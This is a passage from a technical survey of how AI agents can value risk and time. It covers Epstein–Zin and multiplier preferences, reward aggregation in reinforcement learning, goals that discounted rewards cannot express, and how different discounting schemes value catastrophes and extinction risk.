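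An agent that maximises an expected discounted sum cannot copy the cautious robot. It must value parcels in proportion to their number to rank sure streams the same way, and it then prefers the mountain road. Valuing each day at the square root of its parcels could make it cautious, but would change its ranking of sure streams. The robots prefer a stream with no parcels today and 100 tomorrow, worth 90, to one with 40 parcels on each day, worth 76. With square roots, the first stream is worth 9 and the second about 12. In an additive model, an agent that dislikes variation between possible outcomes must also dislike variation between days.

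### Epstein–Zin and multiplier preferences

The most widely used special case comes from a 1989 paper by Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin. Both u and φ are power functions, and the formula is usually written as

V^ρ = (1 − β)c^ρ + β(E[V′^α])^(ρ/α)

Risk aversion is 1 − α. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how readily the agent moves consumption between periods when waiting yields more. If α = ρ, the formula reduces to a discounted sum, and risk aversion must equal the inverse of the elasticity. The cautious robot is a limiting case with α = 0.5 and ρ = 1.

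Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent used a different φ, −exp(−x/θ), where a smaller θ means more aversion to risk. Economists call the resulting preferences multiplier preferences or risk-sensitive preferences. With θ = 50, the certainty equivalent of the mountain road is about 28 parcels.

These preferences can also be interpreted as describing an agent that guards against errors in its model of the world. It evaluates each option as if an opponent could change the probabilities to make things worse, subject to a penalty of θ times the distance between the new probabilities and the original ones (measured by relative entropy). For the mountain road, the opponent's best choice is to raise the chance of a blocked road from 50% to 88%. The expected number of parcels falls to about 12, the penalty adds about 16, and the total is again 28. Designers who distrust an agent's forecasts might want this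 caution. But the agent has no evidence that the road is blocked 88% of the time, and for a given θ it is just as cautious when its model is accurate.

Multiplying all consumption by the same number leaves an Epstein–Zin agent's choices unchanged, but it can change the choices of an agent with multiplier preferences. With θ = 50, such an agent prefers the mountain road to 28 sure parcels. If we double the parcel numbers but keep θ at 50, it prefers 56 sure parcels to an even chance of 0 or 200, because it values that gamble at only about 34. To keep the agent's choices the same, a designer who rescales the rewards must rescale θ by the same factor.

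### Paying for information that has no use

Kreps–Porteus agents can care about when they learn something, even if they cannot act on it. Suppose the cautious robot will deliver 10 parcels today and 10 tomorrow, and must take the mountain road the day after. It can find out tomorrow whether the road is blocked, or only on the day of the trip.

If the robot learns late, the value of the trip is 25, so tomorrow's value is 10 + 0.9 × 25 = 32.5 for certain. If it learns early, tomorrow's value is either 10 or 100, which has a certainty equivalent of about 43.3. The difference, discounted to today, is about 9.7, so the robot would give up about 9.7 of today's 10 parcels to find out a day earlier, although the information changes none of its deliveries.

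The sure 10 parcels explain the difference. If the robot learns early, it applies φ to tomorrow's whole value, which includes those parcels even if the trip goes badly, whereas if it learns late, it applies φ to the trip alone, which yields zero in the bad outcome. Without tomorrow's 10 parcels, this robot would not care when it found out. The agent with multiplier preferences and θ = 50 would give up only about 1.4 parcels.

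Such preferences do not fit the framework of gambles over trajectories. Learning early and learning late lead to the same trajectories with the same probabilities, so an agent that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for those gambles must be indifferent to when it learns.

Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014), in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, estimated how large this effect is in models that economists use to explain stock prices. An Epstein–Zin agent prefers early resolution whenever its risk aversion exceeds the inverse of its elasticity of intertemporal substitution, as it does with the usual parameters. They asked what fraction of its consumption, now and in every later period, the agent would give up to have all risk resolved next month. The risk is to consumption, not income, so learning early doesn't help the agent plan.

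With an elasticity of 1.5, the premium is about 24% if risk aversion is 7.5 and 31% if it is 10. These figures assume that changes in consumption growth persist for years. If growth in each period is independent of growth in the last, the premium is about 7–10%. In a model with rare, persistent disasters, it is about 40%.

These numbers follow from parameters chosen to match asset prices and do not measure what anyone has given up to know early. Epstein and colleagues knew of no evidence on how strong this preference is in people. They ask readers to consult their intuition, and most people would probably balk at giving up a quarter of their lifetime consumption. Epstein and colleagues also argue that anxiety, which seems an obvious reason to want to know early, cannot justify the premium within this model. An anxious person would become more willing to bear a risk as its resolution approached,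 which would make their preferences time inconsistent. Kreps and Porteus suggested that the information might have a practical use that the model leaves out.

An AI agent with these preferences might spend money or computing time on forecasts that it could not use. Better planning would not prevent this, because it would not be a mistake under the agent's own objective. A designer could reduce the premium by choosing less risk aversion or a lower elasticity, but would then lose some of the freedom to set the two separately. Other ways of separating them have their own drawbacks. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) study one that generally violates time consistency, and work out the conditions on asset returns under which an investor's choices are still consistent.

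### When a cautious agent picks the worse option

Monotonicity requires that an agent not choose an action if another would turn out better in every circumstance. Few people would object to this requirement. An expected discounted sum always satisfies it, but Epstein–Zin preferences often do not.

Bommier, Harenberg and Le Grand (2016), in *A Bird in the Hand is Worth Two in the Grave*, give a two-period example. Each option gives the agent a sure consumption c₀ now and a consumption c₁ later that depends on a fair coin. The agent's utility is (√c₀ + 1/E[1/√c₁])².

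| | Paid now | Later, if tails | Later, if heads | Utility if tails | Utility if heads | Utility before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 9.00 | 21.58 | 11.91 |
| Option 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 9 | 8.97 | 19.49 | 12.15 |

Option 1 gives higher lifetime utility whichever way the coin lands. If the agent could see the result before choosing, it would always choose option 1. But if it has to choose before the toss, it chooses option 2.

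This happens because the agent applies its aversion to risk only to the second period, where Option 1 looks bad because it might pay only 1. Option 1's larger payment in the first period makes up for this, but the agent adds that payment only after it has marked down the gamble. Bommier and colleagues show that the same can happen with savings. An Epstein–Zin agent that doesn't know its future income may save even more than it would if it knew its income would be low, although saving less would give it higher lifetime utility whether its income turned out high or low.

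*On Monotone Recursive Preferences* (Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand, 2017) characterises every recursive preference that is also monotone. Uzawa–Epstein and multiplier preferences qualify, but several Epstein–Zin models do not. *Recursive Preferences, the Value of Life, and Household Finance* (Bommier, Harenberg and colleagues, 2020) shows that the exception is an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of exactly 1, at which Epstein–Zin preferences are monotone. *A Robust Approach to Risk Aversion* (Bommier and Le Grand) proves that multiplier preferences are the only class within the Kreps–Porteus family that is stationary, monotone and properly ordered by risk aversion.

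Multiplier preferences are distinctive because a sure gain raises the certainty equivalent by exactly the amount of the gain. If the robots will receive 10 extra parcels whether or not the mountain road is blocked, the certainty equivalent under multiplier preferences rises by 10, while the cautious robot's rises from 25 to about 46.6. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, prove a related result for agents that do not know the probabilities. If an agent with a constant discount factor is both monotone and recursive, a sure gain in utility must raise its certainty equivalent by the same amount. Such an agent can add up discounted utility in each possible future and then judge the totals, so it always prefers an option with a higher total in every future.

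It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In a model of household saving, Bommier and colleagues found that Epstein–Zin and multiplier preferences gave similar results, and that the failure of monotonicity had little impact. But an AI agent may face a much wider range of choices than a household deciding how much to save. If a designer wants to separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time, multiplier preferences seem the safer choice, provided the units of reward are fixed. They can still involve some preference for early information, and like Epstein–Zin preferences, they involve an aversion to persistent risks, which affects how an agent values catastrophes.

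### Learning with other ways of combining rewards

Reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of a state from today's reward and the estimated value of the next state. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, keep this method but replace the sum of rewards with other functions, such as the maximum, range or mean. For a maximum, the algorithm takes the larger of today's reward and the best later one. For a range, it tracks the highest and lowest rewards and subtracts the lowest from the highest at the end. For a mean, it tracks the total and the number of rewards, then divides.

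These changes can alter behaviour even when the rewards stay the same. In a simulated task where an agent must land a spacecraft on the moon, an agent trained on the discounted sum made a balanced landing. One trained on the maximum fired its engines aggressively and was more likely to crash, while one trained on the minimum descended cautiously. Tang and colleagues also trained an agent on the sum minus the variance. It stayed in the air until the run ended, because good and bad landings both produce large rewards or penalties, which increase the variance.

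Recursive alternatives can lose some of the guarantees of the discounted sum. If two guesses about future value differ by 1, an update with the discounted sum reduces the difference to γ, so repeated updates shrink any initial error. Tang and colleagues prove that the correct estimate is essentially unique whenever the update shrinks differences in this way. An undiscounted minimum doesn't always shrink them, because when the worst reward lies in the future, an error about it stays the same size after the update.

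Choosing actions is harder than evaluating them, because the best continuation depends on what came before. Suppose an agent wants a large gap between its highest and lowest rewards, and can continue with rewards of 1 and 2 or with rewards of 8 and 9. If its first reward was 5, both continuations give a gap of 4. If its first reward was 3, continuing with 1 and 2 gives a gap of 2, while continuing with 8 and 9 gives a gap of 6. An agent that remembers only its current state may therefore choose badly.

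Random rewards add a further difficulty. If an agent receives 0 or 1 on each of two fair coin flips, the expected maximum is 0.75, but the maximum of the two expected rewards is only 0.5. An algorithm that stores only averages will compute 0.5. An algorithm has to track probability distributions to get 0.75, and Tang and colleagues leave a full study of this for later work.

A Kreps–Porteus agent has a similar problem when it estimates its certainty equivalent from samples. If the cautious robot tries the mountain road once, it sees 0 or 100 parcels, so its estimate is 50 on average. With two samples, the average estimate is 37.5. The correct value is 25, so a robot that learns from few samples is less cautious than its designer intended.

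Peng and Guo (2026), in *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility*, address this by training a separate neural network to predict the certainty equivalent. One version first learns an ordinary average, which samples can estimate without bias, and then adjusts for risk. On most of their economic and financial problems, the errors were between 0.0001 and 0.001. They had a simulator for each problem, but an agent in the real world may not have one.

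In *Portfolio Optimization under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2026) trained agents with Epstein–Zin utility to invest in 110 South Korean exchange-traded funds. Since a trading program doesn't consume anything, Chang had to invent a consumption variable, set as a fraction of the agent's wealth. The method needs a critic, a network that estimates future value, so it doesn't work with simpler policy-gradient algorithms.

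Over ten test periods, the Epstein–Zin agents had an average Sharpe ratio (return relative to its volatility) of 2.07, compared with 1.22 for agents trained on a discounted sum. The results varied widely between periods, and Chang ran only one trial for each. Dividing the money equally among the funds gave a higher ratio than either method, at 2.3 to 2.7. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can use Epstein–Zin utility, but it is weak evidence that doing so is worthwhile.

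### Preferences that depend on the past

All the Kreps–Porteus agents above judge the future in the same way whatever has already happened to them, but people's judgments often depend on their past. For example, someone used to eating well enjoys a plain meal less than someone used to going hungry. Economists model this with a habit stock, a running average of past consumption against which a person judges each new outcome.

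Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, gives axioms for agents of this kind over a finite number of steps. The agent can compare life paths, each made up of a history and a plan for the remaining steps. The dynamic consistency axiom keeps backward planning possible. It requires that if one plan is at least as good as another in every state that could come next, it is also at least as good now. Haskell proves that under these axioms and some technical conditions, the agent can still compute its value from the present outcome and the value of the continuation, but the rule for combining them and the treatment of risk may depend on the whole history.

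Habit makes it harder to state the usual assumption that more consumption is better. Consuming more today also raises the habit stock, so the same consumption tomorrow gives less enjoyment. Haskell therefore applies this assumption only when the utility of the continuation stays the same.

An agent that had to remember its whole history would soon be unable to plan, because the number of possible histories grows with every step. Like Pitis, Haskell merges histories whose differences don't affect later preferences. In Haskell's version, merged histories must also give equal utility whenever the same plan follows them, and must remain equivalent after any shared next step. Haskell proves that this merging gives the smallest memory that still supports recursive evaluation.

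For example, suppose the habit stock starts at zero, and each day's new stock is half the old one plus half of that day's consumption. Consuming 4 and then 8 gives a stock of 5, as does consuming 8 and then 6. If only the habit stock affects later preferences, the agent doesn't need to remember which of these happened, only that the stock is 5.

Some goals require the agent to remember much more. An agent whose goal is to visit as many different cities as possible has to remember which ones it has already visited. With 100 cities there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, about 10³⁰, so even the smallest sufficient memory can have far too many states for exact planning.

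## Goals that a discounted sum cannot express

Whether a discounted sum can express a goal depends partly on how strict the test is. A weak test requires only that some reward make the desired policy the best one. Any policy that assigns a fixed action to each state passes this test, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A designer who already knows the right action in every state can give a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other.

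But training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, and a policy that earns slightly less total reward than the best one should not be one the designer thinks terrible. Most of the known counterexamples therefore use a stricter test, under which rewards must rank all policies as the designer does. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) applies this test to 17 ways of specifying a goal and finds no single best choice. Five of them can each express a goal that the other four cannot, and the most expressive ones are probably too hard to optimise in general.

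### Goals about an unlimited future

Suppose a robot has one parcel to deliver, and all that matters is whether the parcel ever arrives. The robot can take a shortcut, which delivers the parcel on the next step with probability 0.99 and otherwise loses it in a ravine for good. Or it can wait for a ferry, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming at each step. The ferry is certain to come eventually, so the robot should wait. But if the reward is 1 on arrival and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the shortcut is worth 0.98 and waiting is worth only 0.09.

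Raising γ to 0.99999 fixes this case by making waiting worth slightly more than the alternative. But if the ferry has only a one-in-a-million chance of coming at each step, waiting is again worth only 0.09 with the same γ. For any γ below 1, the robot will make the wrong choice if the ferry's chance of coming at each step is low enough.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no choice of rewards avoids this, even if the rewards depend on the whole history. The rewards must make arriving immediately better, by some margin, than waiting for a ferry that never comes. If rewards are between 0 and 1, everything after step t adds at most γᵗ/(1−γ), which is smaller than that margin when t is large enough. A ferry that almost certainly won't come in the first t steps is therefore worth about the same as one that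 never comes. So the robot still prefers to arrive at once, even by a shortcut with a small enough chance of disaster, although the ferry is certain to come eventually.

A robot that cares only about whether the parcel arrives, not when, violates the condition that the very distant future matters little. Under that condition, if arriving now is better than never arriving, it is also better than arriving after a long enough delay. This robot considers arriving now and arriving after any delay equally good. An undiscounted sum can express its goal, as long as the robot gets the reward only once.

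A discounted sum fails in the same way for goals of the form "never let this happen". Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant with an old valve. Repairing the valve has a 1% chance of causing a leak at once but leaves no risk afterwards. If the agent leaves it alone, the chance of a leak is one in 100,000 at each step, so a leak is certain eventually. With a reward of −1 for a leak and a γ of 0.99, the expected discounted sum is about −0.01 with the repair and about −0.001 without it, so the agent leaves the valve alone.

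### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

A discounted sum can also misrank policies by their long-run average reward. Suppose a robot can earn 1 per step from now on, or spend 100 steps building a depot and then earn 2 per step forever. Building the depot doubles the robot's long-run average reward, but at γ = 0.99 the first plan has a discounted value of 100 and the second only 73. For any γ below 1, the discounted sum ranks the first plan higher if the depot takes longer to build than discounting takes to halve a reward's value.

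If the agent maximises the average itself, it will build the depot however long that takes. But the average violates Koopmans's sensitivity condition. A robot that delivers 1,000 extra parcels at the start and then matches its rival forever ranks no higher than the rival.

A small flaw in a policy can also change its average reward completely. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step in a warehouse and nothing once it leaves, and it can't come back. If it never leaves, its average is 1. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving at each step, its average is 0, because it is certain to leave eventually. With γ = 0.99, the two policies are worth 100 and 99.99. Subramani and colleagues prove that discounted Markov rewards can never produce such a jump.

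Blackwell optimality is a form of patience that also takes the short run into account. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every γ between some threshold and 1. When two policies have the same long-run average, this criterion favours the one that gains more along the way, so the 1,000 extra parcels count.

The threshold depends on the environment. It is about 0.9931 if the depot takes 100 steps to build, and 0.99993 if it takes 10,000. An agent that doesn't know its environment can't tell whether its γ is high enough.

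With infinitely many states, there may be no Blackwell-optimal policy. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a single reward, which grows while the agent waits. The best time to collect it is the third step if γ is 0.9 and the 31st if γ is 0.999, and it keeps getting later as γ approaches 1. A perfectly patient agent has no best plan, because it can always get a larger reward by waiting one more step but gets nothing if it waits forever.

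### Temporal logic

Designers can also write the goal as a logical formula instead of using rewards. In linear temporal logic, formulas use operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". A designer might write "always avoid the stairs and eventually reach the kitchen", and the agent would maximise the probability that the formula comes true.

This works for the parcel and valve examples, but a formula is either true or false of a trajectory. In a deterministic environment, a single formula therefore can't rank three parcels above two and two above one.

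Some formulas can be expressed as an average reward. For "eventually reach the kitchen", the robot can receive 0 per step until it gets there and 1 per step from then on, even if it leaves again. Its long-run average reward is 1 if it ever arrives and 0 if it doesn't.

The goal "return to the charger again and again, forever" is harder to express. Suppose one option gives a 99% chance that the agent charges at every step and a 1% chance that it never charges, while another guarantees a charge once every million steps. Only the second is certain to achieve the goal, but a reward of 1 per charge gives the first a far higher score. Alur and colleagues prove that no single reward rule with a finite memory of such events works in every environment. They left open whether a rule tailored to the environment's states and actions could work. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives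 via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) studies how to translate such goals into long-run average reward while preserving the best policies.

### Why patient goals are hard to learn

Suppose an agent must choose one of two pumps to run forever, and its goal is that the pump never fails. One pump never fails, and the other fails with a probability of one in a million at each step, but the agent doesn't know which is which. After 1,000 trials of each pump, there is a 99.9% chance that it has seen no failure. Yet its probability of success is 1 with one pump and 0 with the other. More trials would help it detect this fault, but they could still miss an even rarer one.

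Alur and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that no learning algorithm can give a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee for "never" goals. A PAC guarantee limits how often an algorithm will propose a bad policy, and the limit depends only on the size of the problem and the accuracy required, not on the unknown probabilities. Such guarantees exist for discounted rewards, but according to the 2024 work on translation, they are also impossible for temporal logic in general and for long-run average reward. Some algorithms eventually converge on the best average reward, under certain assumptions about the environment, but a designer can't tell from this when to stop training.

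If a failure gives a reward of −1 and γ is 0.99, choosing the wrong pump lowers the discounted sum by only about 0.0001. Discounting therefore makes the problem learnable by making the agent almost indifferent to the fault. This is reasonable if someone will replace the pump next year, but much less so if a single failure at any time would be a disaster.

### Treating every period equally

Perfect patience may seem to require only that it doesn't matter when a good thing happens. Economists call this condition anonymity. As *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) explains, under anonymity two streams of utility are equally good if swapping the utilities of any two periods turns one into the other.

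In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond proved that no ranking of all infinite streams satisfies anonymity, strong monotonicity and continuity together. Strong monotonicity requires that a stream get better whenever one period improves and none gets worse. Continuity requires that small changes, even if they affect every period, never cause a jump in the ranking. *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity* (2024) states both conditions formally.

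To see why, take a stream whose first period is worth 1 and whose later periods include every fraction from 0 to 1.

1. Pick out eleven periods worth 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0, including the first period.
2. Rearrange their values so that the first period gets 0 and each of the other ten gains 0.1. By anonymity, the new stream is exactly as good as the original.
3. Do the same with 101 periods in steps of 0.01, then with smaller and smaller steps. The first period always falls to 0, while the gain in any other period shrinks towards nothing.
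4. By continuity, the original must be exactly as good as a stream in which the first period loses everything and no other period gains. But strong monotonicity makes the original better.

A discounted sum avoids the conflict by violating anonymity. The long-run average satisfies anonymity and continuity, but it replaces strong monotonicity with a weaker condition that *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) calls uniform Pareto. Bowling and colleagues' comparison of running totals satisfies anonymity and strong monotonicity but not continuity.

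*On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) describes a 2003 result by Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra that, even without continuity, no function can assign a number to every stream in a way that respects both anonymity and strong monotonicity. This matters for AI agents because most reinforcement learning algorithms work by estimating such numbers.

Economists have since looked for weaker forms of monotonicity that would allow a numerical value. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) examines one that applies only if all but finitely many periods improve. Whether a suitable function exists depends on the form of monotonicity and on which levels of utility are possible. These problems don't arise if the future has a known end, because an undiscounted sum then meets all three of Diamond's conditions.

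### Goals about patterns

A discounted sum can fail to express even a goal that has nothing to do with the distant future. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions. The states could be two rooms that an agent moves between, each with a red button and a blue one. The designer finds two policies acceptable: pressing red in the first room and blue in the second, or the reverse.

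The value of a policy is the discounted reward from the first room's button plus that from the second room's button.

| Policy | Reward from the first room | Reward from the second room |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | red | blue |
| Acceptable | blue | red |
| Unacceptable | red | red |
| Unacceptable | blue | blue |

The two acceptable policies together use each of the four rewards exactly once, as do the two unacceptable ones, so both pairs have the same combined value. Therefore, no choice of rewards or γ can make both acceptable policies worth more than the unacceptable ones.

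A discounted sum can fail to express a goal of steadiness for a similar reason. Abel and colleagues also consider an agent that should always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. After a step north, for example, the agent should prefer to keep going north. But memorylessness requires that the first step not change how the agent ranks what follows. Bowling and colleagues show that the button example likewise violates temporal γ-indifference, the fifth axiom of the Markov Reward Theorem.

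Several other natural goals violate memorylessness. Under the worst-day rule, improving tomorrow has no value if today was worse than tomorrow would be anyway. For an agent with a habit, past consumption changes how much it enjoys a meal. A robot that should deliver between 9 and 11 parcels gains from one more parcel if it has delivered 8, but loses if it has delivered 11.

Abel and colleagues give a fast test for whether rewards can express a given set of acceptable policies. For each policy, they calculate how often it takes each action in each state, giving later times less weight. The policy's value is the sum of the rewards, each weighted by the matching figure. Linear programming then either finds rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good and better than all others, or proves that none exist.

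They ran the test on batches of 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every batch, rewards could express only some of the sets, and they could express fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. This suggests that inexpressible goals are not rare, although a random set of policies is a poor guide to what people want from an agent.

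### Risk aversion

Caution about the total reward also depends on the past. Skalse and Abate compare a sure reward of 5 with an even chance of 11 or 0. The gamble averages 5.5, but a cautious designer might want the agent to take the sure 5.

One way to model caution is to maximise the expected square root of the total reward. An agent that has earned nothing so far then values the sure reward at 2.24 and the gamble at 1.66, so it takes the sure reward. If it has already earned 100, it values the sure reward at √105, or about 10.25, and the gamble at about 10.27, so it takes the gamble. A Markov reward can't produce this change if the state is the same in both cases.

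Skalse and Abate prove a general version for any γ of at least 0.5. If two Markov reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories alike, their totals can differ only by an added constant and a positive scale factor. So changing the rewards can't turn a total into its square root, its logarithm or any other nonlinear function of it. The proof considers every conceivable sequence of states and actions. But in a tree-shaped environment, where each state can be reached in only one way, suitable rewards can produce any such function, because each state determines the full history that led to it.

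### When added memory is enough

That exception suggests that the counterexamples about patterns can generally be answered by letting the state record more of the past. If the state in the button example includes the last button pressed, a reward of 1 for switching colours expresses the goal. More generally, any utility over finite histories can be written as a Markov reward if the state records the whole history, because the state then contains everything needed to calculate each change in utility.

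How useful this is depends on how much the agent has to remember.

| Goal | What the state must record | Size of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Press a different button in each room | The last button | One bit |
| Make the worst day as good as possible | The worst day so far | One number |
| Consume well relative to habit | The habit stock | One number |
| Keep the total within a range | The running total | One number |
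| Visit as many of 100 cities as possible | The cities visited so far | 100 bits |
| An arbitrary goal | Everything so far | Grows with every step |

The running total is especially useful because it lets the agent weigh what it already has against what it might still earn. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) calls this total the agent's stock. At each step, the agent adds the latest reward to its stock and divides the result by γ. With γ = 0.9, a first reward of 9 gives a stock of 10, because a reward of 9 at the first step counts for as much as 10 at the second.

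A designer can also choose the starting stock. If it is −10, an agent that tries to bring its final total to zero will aim to earn 10. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained an agent this way on the Atari game Pong, and it could reach various scores on request without retraining. Their method must also predict the whole distribution of future rewards. They show that ordinary dynamic programming, which predicts only averages, can't handle all the same goals even when it is given the stock.

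Memory is less helpful when the record is long. A hundred bits are easy to store, but an agent has to learn what to do for every possible set of cities or find a pattern that covers many of them. If the state contains the entire history, no state occurs twice within a run, so the agent can't simply reuse what it learned earlier in that run. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent with limited resources may be unable to compute such a reward.

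The reply also covers only utilities over finite histories. It doesn't solve the problem of the robot waiting for the ferry, because Alur and colleagues' proof already allows rewards that depend on the whole history. After any finite wait, the robot still doesn't know whether the ferry will ever come.

### Goals that break the axioms for gambles

An agent that maximises expected total reward ranks gambles by an average, so its preferences satisfy the independence and continuity axioms. If a goal violates either axiom, no sum of rewards can rank every gamble correctly, however much the state records.

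An agent might have the goal of succeeding with a probability of at least 50%, with nothing gained from a higher probability. It prefers success to failure, so the independence axiom requires it to prefer certain success to a coin flip between the two, because these options differ only in what happens if the coin lands tails. But the agent finds them equally good. Subramani and colleagues prove that no utility function over trajectories can express this kind of goal.

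Several ways of combining objectives also break independence. Suppose a robot delivers parcels to two villages, and its designer judges each plan by the lower of the two villages' expected numbers of parcels. Plan A gives the villages 10 and 0 parcels, plan B gives them 0 and 10, and plan C gives them 4 each. A and B are both worse than C, but a coin flip between A and B is better than C because it gives each village an expected 5 parcels.

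Weighting the villages doesn't help. With weights w₁ and w₂, the average score of A and B is 5(w₁ + w₂), while C scores 4(w₁ + w₂). As long as the weights add up to more than zero, at least one of A and B must beat C. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a single Markov reward can express a ranking based on several expected totals only if a weighted sum of those totals gives the same ranking. They assume one discount factor throughout, so the result doesn't cover people who discount at different rates.

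If the designer instead cares about how many parcels the worse-off village actually receives in each run, the goal satisfies the axioms for gambles. The flip between A and B then always leaves one village with nothing, so it is no better than A or B alone. An agent can pursue this goal if its state records a running total for each village.

A limit on an expected total can cause a similar reversal. Suppose a taxi agent should earn as much as possible while averaging no more than one late trip a day. Plan A earns 5 with no late trips, and plan B earns 10 with two, so only A is allowed. Now suppose that, under either plan, the taxi has a 50% chance of staying in the garage. Plan A then earns 2.5 on average. Plan B earns 5 with an average of one late trip, so it is allowed and the agent prefers it. Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this kind can break both independence and continuity.

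Memory can still help an agent find the best policy for some goals that break the axioms. One such goal is to maximise the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, known as the conditional value-at-risk. It breaks the independence axiom, but Ávila Pires and colleagues describe a method that chooses a suitable starting stock and then maximises an expected utility.

### Absolute priority

Some designers want one goal to come before everything else. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study an agent for which any gamble with a chance of disaster, however small, is worse than any gamble without one. They call this condition Safety First.

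Safety First violates continuity. A robot with this goal prefers 100 parcels to 10, and 10 parcels to a serious accident. Continuity requires some probability of an accident at which a gamble between 100 parcels and the accident is as good as 10 parcels for certain. No such probability exists, because the robot prefers the gamble when the probability of an accident is zero and prefers the 10 parcels when it is any higher.

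A large penalty can't fully imitate this. If the penalty for an accident is a million units, the robot will accept a one-in-a-billion risk of an accident for any gain above 0.001 units.

A theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954 describes what remains when preferences satisfy every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except continuity. Utility becomes a list of numbers, which the agent compares lexicographically, as in a dictionary. It looks at the first number and considers the next only to break a tie. Shakerinava and colleagues add memorylessness and derive a formula for sequences:

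u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ)

Here e is the first event and τ is everything after it. The reward r(e) is now a list, and the matrix Γ(e) replaces the discount factor. The form of Γ(e) ensures that a lower priority never affects a higher one. Under Safety First, two numbers are enough, where the first is minus the probability of a disaster and the second measures the expected reward.

Such agents are easier to work with than agents under constraints. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, if every priority has a discount factor below 1, one fixed policy without random choices is best from every starting state. With constraints, the best policy may need to choose at random and may depend on the starting state. But their formula for Safety First does not discount the probability of disaster, so the proof does not cover it. Discounting that probability would make a late disaster count for less than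 an early one.

Absolute priority is also a very strong demand. Almost any two actions differ slightly in risk, so if an agent estimated risks precisely, its second goal would hardly ever affect what it did. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals that allow no trade-off may be uncommon in practice.

Blackwell optimality also gives absolute priority to long-run average reward and uses earlier gains only to break ties. An agent that followed it would give up any finite gain for a permanent increase in reward, however small or delayed.

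### Goals about what remains possible

Other goals concern what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks and give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent doesn't have to return, but it must avoid states from which it couldn't. A modal reward therefore depends on the state, the action and the rules by which the environment moves from one state to another.

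Suppose a door locks behind a robot in one building but not in another. A penalty for using the door is right only in the first building. Memory doesn't help, because the robot's history up to that point may be identical in both buildings.

Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can match a modal one in any single known environment. But no single ordinary reward matches it in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on the environment makes no real difference. To write a suitable ordinary reward for one building, the designer would have to work out every place from which the robot can't return, then do the same for the next building.

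Linear temporal logic doesn't solve this either, because its formulas describe only what happens along a trajectory. Skalse and Abate outline a way for an agent that learns how its environment works to calculate modal rewards for itself. Errors in its model of the environment would then limit how well it could keep its options open.

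## How different time preferences value catastrophes

Agents that behave alike in ordinary times may treat a disaster very differently. A disaster can come far in the future, do permanent damage, or have an unpredictable date, and how an agent responds to each of these features depends on a different part of its objective.

### Harms that come late

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm 200 years away keeps about 0.3% of its weight. An agent with this rate would accept a loss of 1,000 units of reward in 200 years to gain 3 units today.

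Discounting also shrinks the weight of permanent losses. Suppose a dam produces 1 unit a year forever. An agent that discounts at 3% a year values everything the dam will produce from year 200 onwards at about 0.09 units now, so it would let the dam collapse in year 200 in return for 34 days of extra output today. An agent that discounts at 0.1% a year would demand about 820 units. An agent with hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + 0.03t) also starts out discounting at about 3% a year, but no finite gain would be enough, because its weights on the years after 200 add up to infinity. These differences don't come from risk aversion, since every outcome is certain.

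Discounting also makes an immediate disaster matter less, because most of what it destroys lies in the future. Losing the dam today is a loss of 34 units at a discount rate of 3% and about 1,000 at 0.1%. But discounting also shrinks any lasting gains that a risky project may bring. Patience can therefore make an agent more or less willing to take an immediate risk, depending on the sizes of the possible gains and losses.

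### How much extinction risk a planner would accept

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) study a planner who chooses between two economies. One stays under human control and grows by 1.75% a year. Advanced AI runs the other, which grows much faster but may end in human extinction. The planner maximises discounted utility, and extinction has a utility of zero.

The table shows their results for an AI-run economy that grows by 30% a year. In the middle columns, extinction is certain, and the entries show how late it must come for the planner to accept it. In the last two, extinction happens immediately or never. The parameter θ measures risk aversion.

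| Discount rate | Earliest acceptable extinction, θ = 1 | Earliest acceptable extinction, θ = 1.5 | Highest acceptable immediate risk, θ = 1 | Highest acceptable immediate risk, θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 267 years | 3,567 years | 88% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 85 years | 613 years | 69% | 0.22% |
| 3% | 42 years | 196 years | 45% | 0.28% |
| 5% | 30 years | 118 years | 34% | 0.28% |

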